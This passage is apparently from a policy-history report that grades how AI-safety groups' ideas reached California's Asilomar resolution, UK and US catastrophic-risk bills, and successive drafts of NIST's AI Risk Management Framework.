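FLI had much more success with the 23 principles for AI that it published in 2017. They came out of a meeting of AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers that it held that January at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces all of them, in FLI's order and under FLI's headings. It is a concurrent resolution, a statement that both houses pass and that does not need the governor's signature.

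Six of the principles deal with advanced or highly autonomous AI:

- Principle 10 asks that the goals of highly autonomous systems "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation".
- Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- Principle 20 states that advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth".
- Principle 21 calls for planning against the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact.
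- Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that improve or copy themselves.
- Principle 23 reads, in part: "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals".

Of the official texts from before 2023 that mention these subjects, California's resolution comes closest to the groups' own language. The White House used "superintelligent" to advise against worrying about such AI, and the EU's experts confined AGI to a footnote, but California's legislators endorsed a rule about how to build a superintelligence. The resolution counts as copied wording, and its source is certain because it describes the Asilomar meeting.

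The resolution is also not binding. The principles appear in the preamble, in the "whereas" clauses. In the operative part, the legislature only "expresses its support" for them as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. The only action it orders is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author.

That author was Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution was introduced on 5 April 2018 and passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The same page lists 73 sponsors, whom LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) divides into 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one other. Nobody in either house voted against the resolution.

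While the resolution was before the Assembly, Kiley said he wanted to start a conversation with other legislators and put AI "on people's radar", because he expected it to shake up almost every area of policy, according to Nick-Kearney in *Kiley*, an article for the trade news site Techwire. In support, he named the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple, as well as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He said the aim was AI that is safe, consistent with human values and as beneficial as possible. He did not mention extinction or superintelligence. Nick-Kearney also lists FLI and MIRI as backers of the principles, but does not say they suggested the resolution.

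It is unclear whether FLI approached Kiley or he found the principles himself. The resolution counts "more than 1,200" AI researchers among the endorsers "as of March 2018", the month before he introduced it. Whoever wrote the preamble therefore had a recent count of the signatures FLI was collecting, from either its website or its staff.

The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) appeared the day after the Senate vote. It describes the state as "unanimously" adopting "legislation", which makes the resolution sound like a law. Later, FLI staff concede that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations" and credit Kiley with leading the effort. FLI does not claim to have written or proposed the resolution. Apart from the headline, its claim of impact is fairly restrained.

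The handling of a later resolution suggests that the legislators had not paid close attention to what they were endorsing. In June 2023, a few weeks after leading researchers and company heads had signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, another Republican, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis for its members, describes that statement and then says that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat". Yet one page earlier it reprints Principle 21, which refers to existential risks. It explains the principles mainly as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits.

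No organisation, not even FLI, registered support for the 2023 version, and none registered opposition. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists the resolution as failed, with a referral to the Senate's judiciary committee in August as its last recorded step. The same list had passed without a dissenting vote five years earlier. Legislators in 2018 probably read it as a general statement in favour of safe technology and so saw no reason to remove the word "superintelligence".

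### Lord Bird's bill and an American act

CSER's best-documented contribution to a legislative text is to Lord Bird's Future Generations Bill. In 2018, the journal *Futures* published the paper in which Natalie Jones and her co-authors proposed the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Bird, the founder of the magazine *The Big Issue*, became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER on 1 March to discuss his campaign and the bill. The University of Cambridge reports that CSER researchers advised on the drafting and that the bill includes some of the paper's recommendations.

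The university does not say which ones, and no draft with CSER's comments is public. Bird's testimonial is strong evidence about the bill's origin, but not about particular clauses. The bill also had an obvious model in the Well-being of Future Generations Act, which the Welsh assembly passed in 2015, three years before the paper. That act required public bodies to consider the long term and set up a commissioner to monitor them, and Bird wanted much the same for the whole United Kingdom. The bill's design seems to have come from the Welsh act, though CSER may have persuaded Bird to propose it.

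The grade is "adopted idea", with two qualifications. This was a private member's bill, which the government did not write or help pass into law. It also concerned how public bodies should plan for the future, so any bearing on advanced AI would have been indirect.

Senators Portman and Peters sponsored the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in the United States. It puts the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of coordinating the assessment of global catastrophic risks, and of planning how to keep the population alive after the worst events.

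Like the groups, the act separates existential risk from global catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, had defined the term in very similar words, as the risk of significant harm to global human civilisation. A congressional drafter looking for a definition would have found theirs quickly. The similarity suggests that the wording came from the existential-risk literature, but it isn't evidence that a meeting or a lobbyist was involved.

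The drafters limited existential risk to extinction, which left out the part of Bostrom's definition that depends on a view about how good the distant future could be. An official can estimate deaths or the loss of power grids, but would struggle to estimate unrealised potential.

The list of dangers that the assessment must cover does not name AI. It ends with intentional or accidental threats "arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", a category so broad that somebody had to decide later what it included. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND operates for it. The assessment that RAND published in 2024, two years after Congress passed the act, treated AI as one of six threats. Matheny was by then RAND's president. AI thus entered the government's work under this act through RAND's assessment.

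The act clearly draws on the groups' ideas, but it is unclear who lobbied for it or how those ideas reached the senators. Several organisations in the field welcomed the act and have since pressed the government to carry it out, but none has published a draft that predates the senators' bill. The act is graded as an adopted idea, although its definition comes close to copied wording.

### NIST's framework, draft by draft

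The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for American government and industry, offers a fuller test. A law that took effect in January 2021 required it to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST asked for comments that July, published a short concept paper in December, circulated drafts in March and August 2022, and issued version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. It invited comments at every stage before the last and put them online. Readers can therefore see when a phrase was added or removed and who was writing to the agency at the time.

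Alignment researchers had reached NIST before Congress did. In 2019, when the agency was planning its role in AI standards, Stuart Russell's Center for Human Compatible AI at Berkeley sent a long response addressed to Elham Tabassi, who later led the work on the framework. The centre argued that nearly all AI rests on one mistaken idea, that a designer can write down a fixed objective and have the machine pursue it as well as possible. It said that people cannot state their objectives fully and correctly, and that a machine that optimises the wrong one can do unlimited harm. Its present-day example was social media software that maximises clicks.

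The centre's remedy was the "assistance game", a mathematical model in which the machine tries to maximise the person's payoff without knowing at first what that payoff is. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to the person and let itself be switched off. The letter also proposed that companies publish an account of their products' possible side effects, that outside auditors study large groups of users over periods of up to ten years, and that people other than a system's developers assess its trustworthiness.

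Some of these proposals have counterparts in version 1.0:

- NIST wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. This is the centre's idea, but American bank regulators had asked for the same separation in their 2011 guidance on financial models. The grade is adopted idea at most.
- Organisations should identify and document the likely harms and benefits of a system. NIST doesn't ask them to publish the result, which was the point of the centre's proposal.
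- Organisations should have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. The centre wanted machines with no incentive to resist, whereas NIST is asking whether staff know which switch to press and who may press it.
- The assistance game has left no trace.

The letter arrived more than three years before Version 1.0 of the framework, so it is unlikely to be the source of any particular sentence. It does show that the agency's staff had the argument for alignment on file before the framework existed.

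The word "catastrophic" has a more eventful history.

| Stage | Date | Wording on extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | July 2021 | Risks to individuals, organisations and society |
| Concept paper | December 2021 | "Catastrophic risks to society", and the alignment of "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" |
| First draft | March 2022 | Some risks are latent now and may grow as AI systems evolve |
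| Second draft | August 2022 | Stop development and deployment where "catastrophic risks are present" |
| Version 1.0 | January 2023 | The same instruction, as one case of "unacceptable negative risk levels" |

The concept paper was the high point for the existential-risk groups. In it, NIST wrote that anyone dealing with possible catastrophes should consider the combined risk from improbable but very serious effects of AI, and "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". An engineer who wrote standards for face recognition or cryptography would not naturally use that last phrase, which is in the language of people who expect AI to keep growing more capable and doubt that its goals will stay under control.

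The sentence appeared after the first round of comments, and nothing in NIST's request for information had prompted it. FLI and researchers at Berkeley had both answered that request, and FLI's later comments pressed the same concern about improbable but very serious outcomes. The sentence very probably came from one of these responses. It can't safely be credited to FLI alone, because several groups shared the vocabulary and NIST did not say whose comment it was following. It is graded as an adopted idea, in language close to the groups' own.

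The first full draft, in March, no longer included the sentence on alignment. It has a milder passage in its discussion of how to measure risk, where NIST observes that some risks are hard to see at present and may increase over time. That could describe advanced AI, but it applies equally to a credit-scoring program whose data slowly go out of date. NIST gave no reason for the change. It may have cut the sentence because the framework was becoming a manual for organisations that buy and build ordinary systems, and a bank's risk manager could not use an instruction to align an advanced AI. A commenter or another agency may also have objected. Whatever the reason, the grade for the alignment sentence is removal.

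In June 2022, between the two drafts, Anthony Barrett and three Berkeley colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke, published a paper of guidance written expressly for NIST to use. They pointed out that NIST had itself recognised catastrophic risks and had yet to tell anyone how to manage them. They offered text on several subjects:

- how to look for unintended uses and misuse of a system
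- how to include "catastrophic-risk factors" in an impact assessment
- how to identify harm to human rights
- how to report all of this to others

Barrett and his colleagues did not have to persuade NIST that the danger existed, because they could quote NIST's own concept paper. They also wrote in the agency's format, as steps that a risk manager could follow, and steps are much easier to adopt than an argument.

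The August draft contains advice that the outside groups would welcome. Where harm is imminent or already occurring, or where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying the system until they have dealt with the risks. Among American official texts on managing AI from before 2023, the draft comes closest to advising a halt to work on a dangerous system. Version 1.0 keeps the advice with small changes.

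The timing fits Barrett and his colleagues and the comments on the March draft equally well as sources of the wording. The word "catastrophic" is poor evidence that the wording came from outside, because NIST had already used it for nearly twenty years. Its 2004 standard for classifying federal computer systems reserves the highest category for breaches with a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect", meaning something like a major financial loss or the loss of lives at one organisation. The European Commission's proposed AI law of April 2021 also had a category of "unacceptable risk", which may be the source of the phrase in version 1.0.

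NIST's framework omits most of the detail that Barrett and his colleagues proposed. It does not define catastrophic risk or list the factors that would reveal it. NIST also declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so the company developing a system decides whether the condition for stopping has been met. The instruction is graded as an adopted idea in a weaker form, and the June paper is one of several likely contributors.

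Version 1.0 does not mention existential risk, AGI or superintelligence. Its diagram of possible harms includes harm to the global financial system, supply chains and the planet, but not human extinction. The framework also does not mention that the agency had once written about aligning ever more powerful systems.

In November 2023, Barrett, Newman and others at Berkeley published the missing detail in their own profile for general-purpose AI. The profile follows the order of NIST's framework and contains guidance for developers of the largest models on applying it to catastrophic risks. NIST had encouraged outsiders to write such profiles, so the Berkeley researchers could use the framework's structure without the agency having to agree to their wording.
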